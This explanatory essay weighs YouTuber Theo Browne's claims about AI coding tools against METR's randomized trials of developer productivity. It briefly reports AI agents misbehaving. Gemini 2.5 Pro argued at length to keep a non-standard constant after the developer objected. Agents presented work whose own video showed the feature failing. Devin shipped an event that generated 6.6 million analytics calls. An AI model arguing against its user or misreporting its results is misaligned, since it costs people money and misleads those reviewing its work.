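# Theo Browne on whether AI tools speed up developers

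## Who is Theo Browne, and what did METR's 2025 trial find?

Theo Browne, who goes by Theo or t3.gg online, is a software developer, founder and YouTuber. He uses AI coding tools heavily and comments on the evidence about whether they make developers faster. The main study in that debate is a randomized controlled trial published in July 2025 by Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Such a trial assigns conditions at random so that a difference in outcome can be attributed to them. Experienced developers of open-source software (software whose code anyone may read and change) took 19% longer to complete their tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

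### Browne's work and audience

Browne has written software for nearly two decades, including five years at the livestreaming service Twitch. He then founded Ping Labs, which made tools for people who stream together and joined the startup programme Y Combinator in its Winter 2022 batch, according to a conference biography, AI Engineer's *Theo Browne*. In Indie Hackers' *Theo Browne on how he's bringing in over $1M/yr as a creator*, he says he started his YouTube channel because programming videos offered "very little for experienced software engineers". His main products are now T3 Chat, a subscription app for talking to AI models, and T3 Code, a free open-source tool for writing software with AI. He says T3 Chat brings in at least a million dollars a year and T3 Code passed 60,000 users within a few months. He has also invested in over 100 Y Combinator companies, according to TBPN Digest's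 *Theo Browne on Ping Labs, building creator tools after Twitch* (2025), a short summary of an interview.

Developers listen to him on AI tools partly because he speaks to senior engineers and builds products with the tools he discusses. He told Indie Hackers that more than 2,000 people watch his live streams, and that he used existing AI tools to prototype T3 Code and rule out designs before starting the real version. According to AI Engineer's summary of his talk at a 2026 conference, he argued that work that once needed a startup can now be a side project. He also has money at stake, since T3 Chat earns its revenue from people who want to use AI, and sponsors pay for nearly all of his video work. That doesn't make his arguments wrong, but he isn't a disinterested reader of a study that found AI slowed people down.

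### How the trial worked

Most earlier research had found gains. In a 2023 experiment by Peng and colleagues, developers with AI assistance finished 56% faster, but their task was to write a very basic web server, a kind of program that appears often in AI models' training data. Other studies followed real work and counted lines of code or pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review before they go into a project). Those counts can rise without anyone getting more done, because AI can write wordier code and developers can split the same work into more pull requests. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both problems in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* by timing real tasks that developers had defined in advance. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, lists their trial as the first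 independent randomized one in the literature it covers.

METR recruited through professional networks, online forums and direct messages to active contributors on the code-hosting site GitHub. Fifty-one developers filled in an interest survey, and the results cover 16 of them. These 16 knew their projects well, having worked on them for an average of five years and made an average of 1,500 commits, or saved sets of changes. The projects averaged about ten years old and 1.1 million lines of code, and included the machine-learning library scikit-learn and the main compiler for the Haskell language. Domenic Denicola, who has written an essay about taking part, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. He completed 17 tasks, eight with AI allowed and nine without. METR paid participants $150 an hour.

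Each developer began by listing real issues in their project, such as bugs to fix, features to add and code to reorganise. METR asked them to split anything longer than two hours where they could. The developer estimated how long each issue would take with and without AI. After that, METR flipped a simulated coin to mark the issue "AI allowed" or "AI not allowed". (It randomised 25 early issues differently; leaving those out gives a slowdown of 20%.) The developer then worked through the issues in any order, submitted a pull request for each, and made whatever changes a reviewer asked for.

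When AI was allowed, developers could use any tools they liked, or none. When it was not allowed, they could not use generative AI, including AI autocomplete, but they could still search the web. Most participants used Cursor Pro, the paid version of an AI code editor built on VS Code, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. Cursor has a chat window and a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs commands and tests its work over many steps with little supervision. METR provided subscriptions to those who had none, and a half-hour introductory call with basic training. Before the trial, 93% of participants had used tools like ChatGPT and 44% had used Cursor. People have since disagreed about how much the Cursor figure matters.

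Developers reported the minutes they spent actively working before review and on changes afterwards, so time spent waiting for a reviewer didn't count. Self-reported time is an obvious weakness, but the screen recordings gave a similar result. On the tasks with usable recordings, Becker and colleagues found a slowdown of 24% using the developers' own figures and 25% using the length of the recordings. They also checked the videos for cheating and found that developers had used AI on three of 54 recorded tasks where the rules forbade it. The developers all knew which condition they were in, a limit of the design that the recordings can't fix.

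### The result and the perception gap

The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The quantity of interest is the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time without it, minus one. A positive number is a slowdown and a negative number a speedup. Dividing the raw averages gives a slowdown of 34%, but chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI-allowed group: developers had forecast 116 minutes without AI for those, against 106 for the others. So the trial's main estimate comes from a regression that takes the forecast into account:

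log(time) = α + β × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here β is the effect of allowing AI on tasks of equal forecast difficulty, and the percentage change is e^β − 1, or 19%. METR (2026) gives the confidence interval, the range of effect sizes plausible given the data, as +2% to +39%. The data therefore favour a slowdown, but its size is very uncertain, and a trivial one is just about compatible with them.

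Set beside what people expected, the result looks stranger.

| Estimate | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts, before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimates, after the study | −20% |
| 34 economics experts | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Measured | +19% |

The outside experts had a detailed description of the study, including the projects and the developers' experience with AI, and METR offered to pay them for accurate predictions. Their predictions were still less accurate than the participants' own.

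At a 19% slowdown, a task that takes 60 minutes without AI takes about 71 minutes with it. A developer who believes AI cut the time by 20% must think the task would have taken about 89 minutes without it, since 71 is 80% of 89. They therefore believe AI saved them 18 minutes, although it added 11. The perception gap is this difference between how much developers believe AI changed their speed and how much it actually did.

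The post-study figure is rough. In an exit survey, each developer gave a single multiplier for the whole study, and METR averaged these, weighting each by the number of tasks the developer had done. But this is close to what developers ordinarily do when they tell a colleague that AI has made them twice as fast. The developers' forecasts tracked actual task durations fairly well, with correlations of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. They badly misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed, but they were roughly right about which tasks it would help with most. There was no slowdown on the tasks where they predicted the biggest savings, a third or more.

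The gap between how much time developers thought AI saved them and its measured effect is the more robust of the two findings. In a note on how it presented the trial, METR (2025) says it considered the phrase "Developers Overestimate Speedup" for its main chart for this reason. Even if the true effect were a 2% slowdown, the mild end of the confidence interval, developers who believed in a 20% saving would still be off by 22 percentage points. METR's staff also thought the gap was more likely than the slowdown to hold in other settings. They still led with the slowdown because they were confident in their measurement, and because playing it down would have meant trusting their own views about AI over their data.

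### Where the time went

To compare how developers spent their time with and without AI, METR paid people to label 143 hours of screen recordings at a resolution of about ten seconds, and analysed the 84 hours that passed its quality checks. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more of it prompting the AI, reviewing its output and waiting for it, and one developer admitted to using Twitter during the waits. The share of time with no activity on the screen also rose somewhat.

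On AI-allowed tasks, developers spent about 9% of their working time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. In the 71-minute task above, that would be roughly six minutes of review and cleanup and three of waiting, not counting time spent writing prompts. These shares are approximate because the labellers started with the shorter recordings and many developers didn't record small fixes they made after review.

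Much of the checking produced no usable code, because developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated. Three-quarters of them said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour using AI to try to solve an issue, then threw the changes away and did the work by hand.

### Why it might have happened

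Becker and colleagues went through 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and could not settle the other ten.

Over-optimism, the first of the five, explains why developers kept using AI even though it slowed them down. They were free to stop, and if they had noticed the slowdown and done so, it would have shrunk towards zero. But they thought AI was saving them a fifth of their time, so they had no reason to stop.

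Two more factors concern what the developers already knew. AI slowed them more on kinds of task they had done often and on tasks they could do from memory. One said of a specialised part of the code he maintained, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". AI was more useful on unfamiliar work. A developer who had never worked with Git hooks, scripts that run automatically at certain points in saving and sharing code, estimated that AI had saved him three hours. Much of the experts' knowledge was also unwritten. For instance, an odd-looking line might have to stay because it kept older data working. Models lacked this information, and developers found it hard to put into a prompt.

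The remaining two are about the AI. Developers reported that it did worse in large, complicated projects, where it sometimes edited unrelated parts of a file, and its output was unreliable enough to need all the checking described above.

Most of the evidence for the five explanations comes from interviews and from splitting the 246 tasks into smaller groups. The trial was too small to test many such splits, and Becker and colleagues call the analysis speculative. The explanations are plausible and consistent with one another, but the random assignment of tasks supports only the overall slowdown.

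Some of the unsettled explanations would change what the slowdown means. Perhaps developers traded speed for ease. Several said that working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended. Perhaps they did more within each task. They wrote 47% more code, relative to the task's forecast length, when AI was allowed, but a difference of that size could well be chance, and the developers who reported taking on extra work were slowed down less than the others. Some participants said that being in an experiment had led them to overuse AI. It is also unclear whether the developers used the tools as well as they could have. There may also be a selection effect, a bias caused by systematic differences between the people or tasks in a study and those left out, because developers who rely heavily on AI may not want to join a trial where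 they can't use it half the time.

There is better evidence against the explanations that attribute the slowdown to the study's method. Developers who used similar editors in both conditions still slowed down by 24%, and those who finished every assigned task slowed down by 21%. About 12% of tasks had no review by the end of the study, so METR had to fill in the review time, but even deliberately lopsided assumptions about it gave a slowdown of between 14% and 23%. The models participants used were also not outdated at the time.

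### What the result does not show

The 19% slowdown is an average for 16 people, and about a quarter of them seem to have been faster with AI. Becker and colleagues say they have no evidence about most software developers, since they don't claim that their participants or projects are typical. The result is compatible with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, because two likely causes of the slowdown were the developers' long familiarity with their code and the size of the projects. Becker and colleagues also leave open that people with far more practice using the tools would be faster, or that better ways of prompting and running the same models would reverse the slowdown.

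The tasks covered only part of a developer's job. The developers described them as standard work, though on the small side, and the trial left out design discussions and reviewing other people's code.

The trial measured early-2025 tools. Participants did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus. Becker and colleagues expected that faster and more reliable systems could speed up the same developers on the same projects, and had early evidence for this. Agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet without human help could often write the core of a solution to issues in several of the projects, though they tended to leave out tests and documentation that the maintainers would require. In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with newer tools.

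## How did Browne read the trial, and do his arguments hold?

Searches found no video or talk in which Browne discusses METR's trial, but they did not cover his podcast or his posts on X. He has argued at length about the wider question of who gains from AI and why. Most of those arguments are available only as machine-written summaries of his videos, which are not in his words and may get his emphasis wrong. The exception is a July 2026 talk, which has an automatic transcript.

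### How his view changed

Around March 2025, Browne and ThePrimeagen, a programmer and streamer who is often sceptical of AI tools, spent nearly three hours on video discussing "vibe coding", the practice of accepting AI-written code without reading it. Y Combinator had called vibe coding the future, and its chief executive, Garry Tan, had warned that developers who held back would be left behind. Browne disagreed, according to TwinMind's *My Thoughts On "Vibe Coding" (And Prime)*. He had taken up React, a popular library for building web interfaces, five or six years after its release and had done well with it. He thought latecomers often benefit because they never learn the early patterns that turn out to be wrong. According to the same summary, the pair left open the question of which problems are so complex that AI tools reduce productivity. METR's participants were doing their tasks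 at about that time.

By May 2026 Browne was defending AI coding while making large concessions. In a reply to ThePrimeagen, summarised in YouTube Summaries' *Prime is right about AI* (2026), he agreed that careless AI-written pull requests are a growing burden on reviewers. He also agreed that junior developers who let an agent do everything stop building intuition, and that tools shouldn't merge an agent's work without a human check. But he held that experienced engineers can get more done with agents, and he blamed the problems on how teams work rather than on the technology.

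In his talk that July, *Everything we knew about software has changed*, Browne (2026) gave a reason for the change. "I was wrong when I claimed that we were hitting a wall before," he said, and he described three eras of Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first model he found to use tools reliably enough for everyday coding. Opus 4.5, which impressed him in late 2025, could test its own work and finish tasks that take hours. Mythos could divide a job among other models and check the results.

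METR's participants mostly used 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the trial covers only the first of those eras, and most of Browne's enthusiasm is for later tools. But he also remembers 3.5 Sonnet as a big moment, because it "felt like" the models could suddenly finish real work. METR's participants had the same feeling about the same generation of models while AI was slowing them down. Browne may have been right about his own projects, but his feeling isn't enough to show that he was.

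### Does experience help?

The trial most directly tests Browne's claim that experienced engineers gain from AI. METR's participants were highly experienced and still took longer with AI, so engineering experience alone was not enough to produce a gain with early-2025 tools on that kind of work.

Knowing the code well may even have made AI less useful to them. Goedecke, a software engineer who blogs about AI, finds this the most convincing of METR's explanations. People who know a project that well are already very fast at its normal issues, so AI can save them little time. Suppose an AI draft takes 10 minutes to get and 20 to check and correct. A maintainer who could have written the fix in 25 minutes loses 5 minutes. A newcomer who would have needed 90 minutes saves 40, even if checking and correcting the draft takes them twice as long.

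Browne has made a similar argument about weak engineers. In a video responding to another of Goedecke's essays, he said AI had improved the worst pull requests, according to YouTube Summaries' *AI raises the floor for weak engineers*. They used to be catastrophic, but now they look like ordinary model output, which is wrong in places but mostly works. The engineers who wrote them now rely on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and they gain because the model writes better code than they do.

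That reasoning doesn't carry over to strong engineers, whose own code is better than the model's. Browne answers that capable engineers have enough taste to catch the AI's mistakes, but catching them takes time, as METR's participants found. Good judgement protects the quality of the code, but it makes the work faster only if the AI saves more time on writing than the engineer spends on prompting and checking.

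### Practice with the tools

Browne's claim is stronger if "experienced" means practised with AI. Only seven of the 16 participants had used Cursor before the trial, and Domenic Denicola had tried AI-assisted coding only at weekends. The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) made this objection within days of publication, suggesting that the trial had mainly measured people on a steep learning curve, who were slower because they were fitting an unfamiliar tool into an established way of working. Economists use the term J-curve for productivity that dips when people adopt a technology and rises once they have learned to use it. METR's Joel Becker later discussed J-curves and the participants' familiarity with Cursor at a session listed by AI Engineer.

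The evidence most often cited for a learning curve is one participant in the trial, who had used Cursor for more than 50 hours and was 38% faster with AI. Gergely Orosz reports this result in *Cursor makes developers less effective?* and warns that it is a sample of one.

One developer's result can establish little, as a rough calculation shows. The confidence interval for the whole trial runs from a 2% to a 39% slowdown and is based on 246 tasks. An average participant did about 15 of them, or a sixteenth of the data. Uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so it is about four times as large for one developer, on the logarithmic scale that METR's regression uses. If "38% faster" means 38% less time, the true effect for this developer could plausibly be anywhere between a saving of two-thirds and a slowdown of 15%.

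The same arithmetic applies to the quarter of participants who seemed to get faster. If AI had slowed all 16 by exactly 19%, the noise in each person's result would still have made about 29% of them, or four or five people, look faster. The trial therefore can neither show nor rule out that some developers really gained.

There is also some evidence against the learning-curve objection. Nearly all the participants had used tools like ChatGPT before, and they did not become noticeably faster with AI as they gained practice during the trial. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thought the objection assumed too much, since it implies that developers need more than 50 hours with Cursor before it helps, and that until then it slows them down while they believe they are speeding up.

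That is possible, because people do get worse at a skill while they change their technique. But a developer who feels faster while working more slowly can't tell from their own experience whether they have reached the point where the gains begin. This weakens any argument that uses personal experience as proof that skilled users benefit, and Browne relies heavily on such experience.

According to TIME, Becker and colleagues acknowledged the objection, saying that developers are still learning to get the most out of these models. The obvious test is to repeat the trial with people who have used AI every day for a year. METR tried something close to this, but by February 2026 so many developers were refusing to work without AI that METR considered its new data unreliable.

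A steep learning curve would also complicate Browne's March 2025 defence of being late. If the tools take hundreds of hours to master, people who start late begin well behind. His defence works best if the tools change so quickly that early practice soon loses its value. His account of the three eras suggests that some early practice does, since he used to give 3.5 Sonnet a job one step at a time and later just told Opus 4.5 what he wanted.

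### Is the process at fault?

Quentin Anthony, a participant whom AI did speed up, has described how to use the tools better. Anthony trains AI models for a living and adopted coding assistants early. For the trial, he worked on GPT-NeoX, an open-source library for training large language models. He may be the developer with 50 hours of Cursor experience, so the two aren't necessarily separate cases.

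Anthony read the other participants' public issues and told Engineering Enablement, a newsletter about developer productivity, that they were solid developers, not poor ones as some critics had suggested. He thought people confuse skill at prompting with skill at engineering, and that the trial was "really about task-model fit". Models could already handle documentation, unit tests and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). They struggled with novel functions and with kernels, the low-level routines that run on graphics chips.

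He thinks developers get into trouble when they finish a routine job quickly with a model and are then tempted to use it on a hard one. If they spend half an hour prompting a model and can't get even the outline of a kernel, they have to choose between another half-hour of prompting and starting again by hand. Anthony gives the model ten minutes and then writes the code himself. He also starts a new chat when a model begins to repeat itself or make things up, and carries over only a summary, because irrelevant text in a long conversation confuses it.

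This supports Browne's view that habits matter. The two men describe the temptation in similar terms. Browne compares AI to a slot machine, according to YouTube Summaries' *On "Agentic coding is a trap" post* (2026), and Anthony, quoted in TIME, wrote of pressing "the button that has a 1% chance of fixing everything". Browne said in his talk that one of the nicest things about agents is that nobody has to feel bad about rejecting their work, but Anthony's half-hour with the kernel suggests that developers can still be reluctant to abandon work they have put their own time into.

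But Anthony's advice is one person's explanation of his own good result. With results this noisy, some of the faster participants were probably just lucky, and they would have had explanations too. A trial could easily test Anthony's ten-minute limit by assigning it at random, but METR's did not.

Browne recommends reviewing AI-written code more than once. In a video about a costly mistake by an AI agent, summarised in TwinMind's *AI code is here. We need to be responsible with it*, he says that AI produces more code without reducing the effort of reviewing it, while people's patience for tedious work is falling. Most of METR's participants already read AI-written code closely, and they were still slower. More review can keep bad code out, but it can't turn a slowdown into a speedup, because review itself takes time.

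Browne also wants projects set up so that agents can run the software, test it and show that their changes work, according to another of the YouTube Summaries. This might leave people less to fix, because an agent could find its own errors before anyone looks at the code. He still checks the agent's proof, and has repeatedly had to tell an agent that its video showed the feature failing. The proposal also depends on the model. In his talk, Browne said Opus 4.5, released months after the trial, could test its work and get it into a good state. If so, the technology was a large part of the problem in early 2025, and his claim that process is to blame fits 2026 better than the period METR measured.

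The same goes for running several agents at once. Another of Mowshowitz's readers argued that the perception gap arose because METR measured elapsed time while developers counted only their own effort, and recommended working on two AI tasks in parallel. But METR counted active work, and developers spent too little time waiting for AI to get much done on a second task. An agent that works alone for an hour gives a developer much more time for one.

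### What the timed tasks left out

Browne's strongest argument for a gain concerns work that METR did not measure. In his reply to Lars Fay's article "Agentic coding is a trap", he says that most programs a person would run only once were not worth writing before AI, but now are. METR randomised issues that developers already planned to do, so its estimate leaves out programs that exist only because AI made them quick to write. These programs are a benefit, but a smaller one than the time saved might suggest. For example, a script might take two hours to write by hand and 15 minutes with AI, and be worth 30 minutes of the developer's time. The developer would not have written it by hand, so the gain is its 30-minute value minus the 15 minutes spent, or 15 minutes, rather than an hour and three-quarters.

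The trial also left out costs that appear later, because METR stopped counting time once an issue was finished. According to YouTube Summaries' *Cursor, Claude Code, and Codex All Have a Big Problem*, Browne argues that the companies behind Cursor, Claude Code and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) damaged their own products by building them with early models. Agents copy whatever pattern is easiest to find in a project, and bad patterns are easier to find than good ones, so later models keep spreading the mistakes of earlier ones. The models he blames are from the generation that METR's participants used. If Browne is right, a task could look fast in a trial like this one and still slow down everyone who later works on the code. Strict review in the participants' projects may have kept most bad patterns out.

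The later harm that worries him most is loss of understanding. He agrees with Fay that developers who mainly supervise agents drift away from the code until they can't reason about new features, which both call cognitive debt. He distinguishes this from technical debt, the accumulated shortcuts in the code itself, which he thinks AI is very good at clearing, for instance by applying a new rule across 5,000 files. He rejects Fay's warnings about rising costs and dependence on one supplier, because the price of a given level of ability is falling quickly and developers can switch between tools. But he accepts the central worry, including a paradox he attributes to research by Anthropic, that people who rely too much on Claude lose the skills they need to supervise it well.

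METR did not test what participants understood after finishing a task, so its data can't confirm or refute this. The examples in Browne's reply are mostly anecdotes. One is a post by a 22-year-old who keeps six to eight Claude Code windows open all day, presses Enter to approve about three-quarters of what appears, and reports that he and his friends feel less sharp. Such a loss would matter because the trial's participants relied on unwritten knowledge of their projects to correct the AI, and a developer who never builds up that knowledge can't make the same corrections.

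Browne expects the harm to fall mainly on beginners, people changing careers and developers who never learned the fundamentals. But in his reply to Goedecke he says the outcome really depends on motivation. He predicts that newcomers who use AI to learn will improve very quickly, those who use it to avoid learning will stand still, and the gap between the best and worst engineers will widen. The floor can still rise, because it refers to the code people submit rather than their ability. METR's results modestly support his prediction of rapid improvement, since AI helped more on unfamiliar work, but developers can finish an unfamiliar task quickly without learning from it.

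The motivation argument is also hard to test. If a developer gets nothing from AI, an observer can always decide afterwards that they were unmotivated or used it badly. A fair test would have to measure motivation before the work began. Low motivation is also an unlikely explanation for the slowdown METR found, because the participants were long-standing contributors working on issues they had chosen themselves.

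## What can Browne's own heavy use show?

Browne's use of AI changed so much between early 2025 and late 2026 that any claim about his productivity needs a date. After working step by step with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, he moved to Cursor with Opus models and plan mode, in which an agent writes a plan before it edits anything. By 27 May 2026, according to YouTube Summaries' *New AI coding workflow* (2026), he had dropped that setup too and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for almost everything. He ran it in Codex through his own T3 Code app, on a Mac Mini that kept running when he closed his laptop. His prompts were usually two sentences or less.

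Browne had just spent five days alone building Lakebed, a deliberately rough cloud service for rough apps. He started more than 100 threads, or separate conversations with an agent, nearly all with a single prompt. He reckoned that four or five out of 50-odd had failed on the first try, a success rate of about 90%. But he was the only judge of success. Lakebed was also new, with none of the old code that METR's participants had to work around, so agents could succeed there and still slow down the maintainer of an old project.

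Browne then began to hand over the supervision too. In an undated video, apparently a later one because he was already rebuilding part of Lakebed, he described "loops", in which agents prompt, review and correct other agents. He had tried loops before, but they made too many errors, so he had gone back to carrying messages between steps himself. According to YouTube Summaries' *Loops that prompt agents*, he now asked an agent to split the Lakebed job into about three pull requests. For each one, the agent was to start one thread to write the code and another to review it, repeat until the reviewer approved, then merge the result and move on. He started this at 2:29 a.m. and woke to four merged pull requests.

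The job took none of his time while he slept, which is unlikely to have been true of any task in METR's study. He doesn't appear to have reported how long he spent setting it up and checking it afterwards, and a fair comparison would need both. The loop is also in tension with his view, earlier in May, that tools shouldn't merge an agent's work without a human check.

### Spending and merged changes

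In June 2026 Browne used more than $20,000 worth of AI in 48 hours, some of it in a loop that went badly wrong. This is good evidence that he uses AI heavily, but it is little evidence of what he got for it, because failed loops add to the total just as useful ones do.

The dollar figure may not be what he paid, either. In the loops video, he put his month's use on three $200 subscriptions at about $10,000, roughly 17 times what they cost. He advised against running loops at the prices companies charge without a subscription. Dollar figures like these are better read as a measure of how much work the models did, valued at public list prices.

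The same doubt applies to his most expensive project. In October 2026 TypeScript.fm's *Theo's $420K TS-Rust Port, bun check, and Deno Joins Cloudflare* (2026) reported that he had spent more than $420,000 porting the TypeScript compiler to Rust, a language known for fast programs. TypeScript is a widely used extension of JavaScript, and its compiler checks code for errors. At the $150 an hour that METR paid, $420,000 would buy 2,800 hours of an experienced developer's time, or 70 forty-hour weeks. If Browne got the same discount as on his monthly use, he paid about $25,000, which would buy only four weeks. A person would very probably need more than four weeks to port a compiler, but it is much less obvious that they would need more than 70, and nobody has timed it.

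Browne's company calls the result, pingdotgg's *ts-rust*, experimental. Schwenk (2026), in *tsrs*, describes a separate Rust port, written entirely by agents, that cut the time needed to check his employer's code from 80 seconds to 7. The tooling company VoidZero released that port with him after working closely with the TypeScript team, and Lichter (2026), in *Tales from the Void*, reports that it is up to eight times as fast as TypeScript 7.0. Two such projects in the same month make it much harder to dismiss Browne's as a stunt. By late 2026, agents could do a kind of work that no participant in METR's trial would have given them.

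The speedup measured here is in how fast the compiler runs, not how fast anyone wrote it. A faster compiler can still save developers time. Someone who waits for that check 20 times a day would save about 24 minutes, but a trial that timed only the writing of code would not count that saving.

In October 2026, Browne listed the port among his projects, alongside roughly 370 other merged pull requests in about a month. That is around 12 a day, far more than one person could write and review by hand. But nobody knows how many he would have merged without AI, or how many were worth merging, so the count can't show that AI saved him time.

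Browne's own work shows that the number of pull requests only loosely tracks how much work gets done. During the five days on Lakebed he worked directly on the main copy of the code and needed few pull requests, so counting them would make one of his busiest weeks look nearly idle. The overnight loop produced four pull requests in a few hours because he had asked for the job in pieces.

### An outage and a throwaway program

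A smaller example from Browne's May 2026 reply to Lars Fay shows more about where AI helps. When one of Ping's services went down, Browne pasted the error into Codex and had three agents investigate different theories of the cause in parallel. He compared their findings with the error logs and fixed the fault. According to YouTube Summaries, he said this wouldn't have worked if he hadn't known the system.

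An outage is a good case for parallel agents because users are waiting. Running three agents might take a developer more effort than one careful search and still end the outage sooner. METR measured effort, so its result doesn't contradict Browne here. But he can't say how long he would have taken without the agents. An engineer who knows a system well sometimes finds the fault in five minutes.

In the other story, Browne had AI write a program of about 2,000 lines to manage files on a network storage device. It was written during a file transfer, for that one occasion, and is an example of the run-once programs that METR's trial couldn't measure. The gain depends on what the program was worth to him. It may have saved him an afternoon of tedious sorting, or very little.

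### The 6.6 million events

The best-documented failure Browne has discussed may not be his own. In *AI code is here. We need to be responsible with it*, he described how the coding agent Devin added an analytics event that fired every time a website's banner loaded. In one week it sent 6.6 million events to PostHog, an analytics service that charges by volume. The PostHog bill was $733, on top of $500 for Devin. TwinMind's summary of the video doesn't include a date or name the project's owner, so the case can't be used as evidence against Browne's own workflow or attributed to a particular generation of models.

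It does support his advice about review. The code did what it was meant to do, so it would probably have passed an ordinary test. To catch the mistake, a reviewer had to think about how often a banner loads, and Browne argued that people must know the code well enough to guess what could go wrong. He thought review bots were useful but no substitute for that familiarity, yet his overnight loop relied on agents for that review.

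At METR's rate of pay, $733 is about five hours of a developer's time. A mistake that size would cancel the savings from a few good tasks but not from a good month, and PostHog offers refunds for honest mistakes. The frequency of such mistakes matters most, and a single story, good or bad, can't establish it.

### Two developers whose work was timed

As far as is known, Browne has never had to compare his impressions with measured times. Two of METR's participants have written about making that comparison.

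Domenic Denicola's essay on domenic.me lists 19 tasks, not 17, with AI allowed on nine and not on the other ten. He spent 31.25 hours on them at weekends between 15 March and 20 April 2025. Looking back, he wasn't surprised that AI had slowed him down "while subjectively feeling like a speedup". Getting an agent to produce similar tests felt like a game, and was more fun than writing them himself. But the agents didn't follow the project's conventions and got stuck on trivial jobs such as sorting filenames. One model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, added a constant that isn't in the web's official specifications, and generated long arguments for keeping it when he objected.

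Denicola warns against reading much into his slow times with AI, since he misjudged tasks in both directions, with and without AI. With AI, a performance problem that he expected to take 30 minutes took four hours and seven minutes, and a batch of tests took four hours and 20 minutes instead of one hour. Those two tasks used more than a quarter of his recorded time. Without AI, he fixed one bug in six minutes instead of 20 but took 90 minutes over an infrastructure job that he had expected to take 60. The slow AI tasks might have taken even longer by hand. Even with a recording of every minute, he had to rely on the pooled result to learn how AI had affected his speed.

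METR's researchers gave Ruby Bloom, who works on the code of an online forum, an individual estimate that ran from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speedup. On the logarithmic scale of METR's regression, that range is about five times as wide as the one for the whole trial. Most of it is slowdown, but it includes speedups too, so Bloom could have been right to feel faster.

Bloom also noticed ways of losing time that are easy to forget afterwards. Before the study, Bloom would often look at social media while a prompt ran and stay there long after it had finished. Bloom also lost time repeatedly correcting the same small breaches of convention. By the time METR published, Bloom thought the models had improved so much since February that a slowdown was much harder to believe, but admitted being less confident because of the result. The result is also a reason to be less confident in Browne's testimony.

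Part of Bloom's account supports Browne. Bloom kept important or daunting tasks out of the study, for fear of having to do them without AI, and left out large open-ended projects because they were hard to define in advance. Bloom thought AI might have helped more with those. Lakebed and the compiler port are that kind of work. Denicola expected the real gains to come from running many agents at once, and said he would now give all nine of his AI tasks to parallel agents and review them in turn. Browne already works much like that, but neither he nor Denicola has measured the effect.

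Browne could measure how AI affects his speed himself by following METR's procedure with, say, 50 of his ordinary tasks. If his times varied about as much as those in METR's trial, the result would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.4 either way. That is too imprecise to detect a 19% change, but if AI makes him twice as fast, the plausible range would be 1.4 to 2.8 times and the gain would be clear. Jobs that agents do overnight in batches would be harder to test, because he would have to randomise whole projects or days. He would also have to do about 25 of the tasks without AI, which by late 2026 might be the bigger obstacle.

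### His interests and his criticism

Browne's income gives readers another reason to want measurements. He has AI products, sponsors and start-up investments, and he taught the first week of a paid four-week course on working with agents, which ran from 26 October to 22 November 2026. According to the course's sales page, MEGA.dev's *It's Time to Rethink Everything*, "the workflow became the bottleneck - not the tools". That is very close to Browne's claim that process explains most of the trouble with AI coding. If the tools were at fault, or if skill with them mattered little, the course would have less to teach. He may have believed this claim long before anyone paid him to teach it, but of all his claims, it most needs support from people with no financial interest in it.

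He also criticises AI tools in public, and some of that criticism is convenient for him. He has complained that Anthropic neglects the desktop app for Claude Code and that remote control in the Codex app was broken. T3 Code competes with both. He also objected when Anthropic capped subscription use through outside apps, including T3 Code, at $200 worth, compared with $5,000 through its own command-line tool. These complaints may be accurate, but they don't go against his interests. He still called the Codex app "the best bet for most people", which counts slightly in his favour.

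His warnings about AI coding in general are better evidence that he is candid, because they could put people off things he sells. He says that loops burn through usage and go down wrong paths, and that developers who lean on agents can lose their grasp of the code. But being candid doesn't make him a good judge of his own speed. Denicola and Bloom had no AI course to promote, yet Denicola felt after his AI tasks that they had gone faster than he now thinks they did.

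## What have later measurements shown about the points in dispute?

### Did newer tools remove the slowdown?

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 to see how newer tools had changed the result. Ten of the original 16 developers returned, and 47 new developers joined from a wider range of open-source projects, including some smaller and younger ones. The design was much the same, but METR paid $50 an hour instead of $150. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects.

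METR estimated that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, it estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a speedup on its own.

The evidence that something changed after early 2025 is better. In the first trial, tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it. For the returning developers, that ratio was 0.82, a drop of about 31%. If the two estimates are independent, the plausible range for the drop is roughly 5% to 50%. But the first ratio covers all 16 original participants, while the second covers only the ten who came back, and the tasks may have differed too.

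METR called the data unreliable mainly because of selection effects. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those METR surveyed said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take five hours each without AI and four and a half with it, and the other two take 20 hours each without AI and two with it. All ten take 80 hours without AI and 40 with it, a saving of 50%. If the developer holds back the two long tasks, the remaining eight take 40 hours without AI and 36 with it, and the measured saving is 10%. The regression METR used in 2025 averages proportional changes without giving long tasks more weight, but its estimate would still fall from 42% to 10%.

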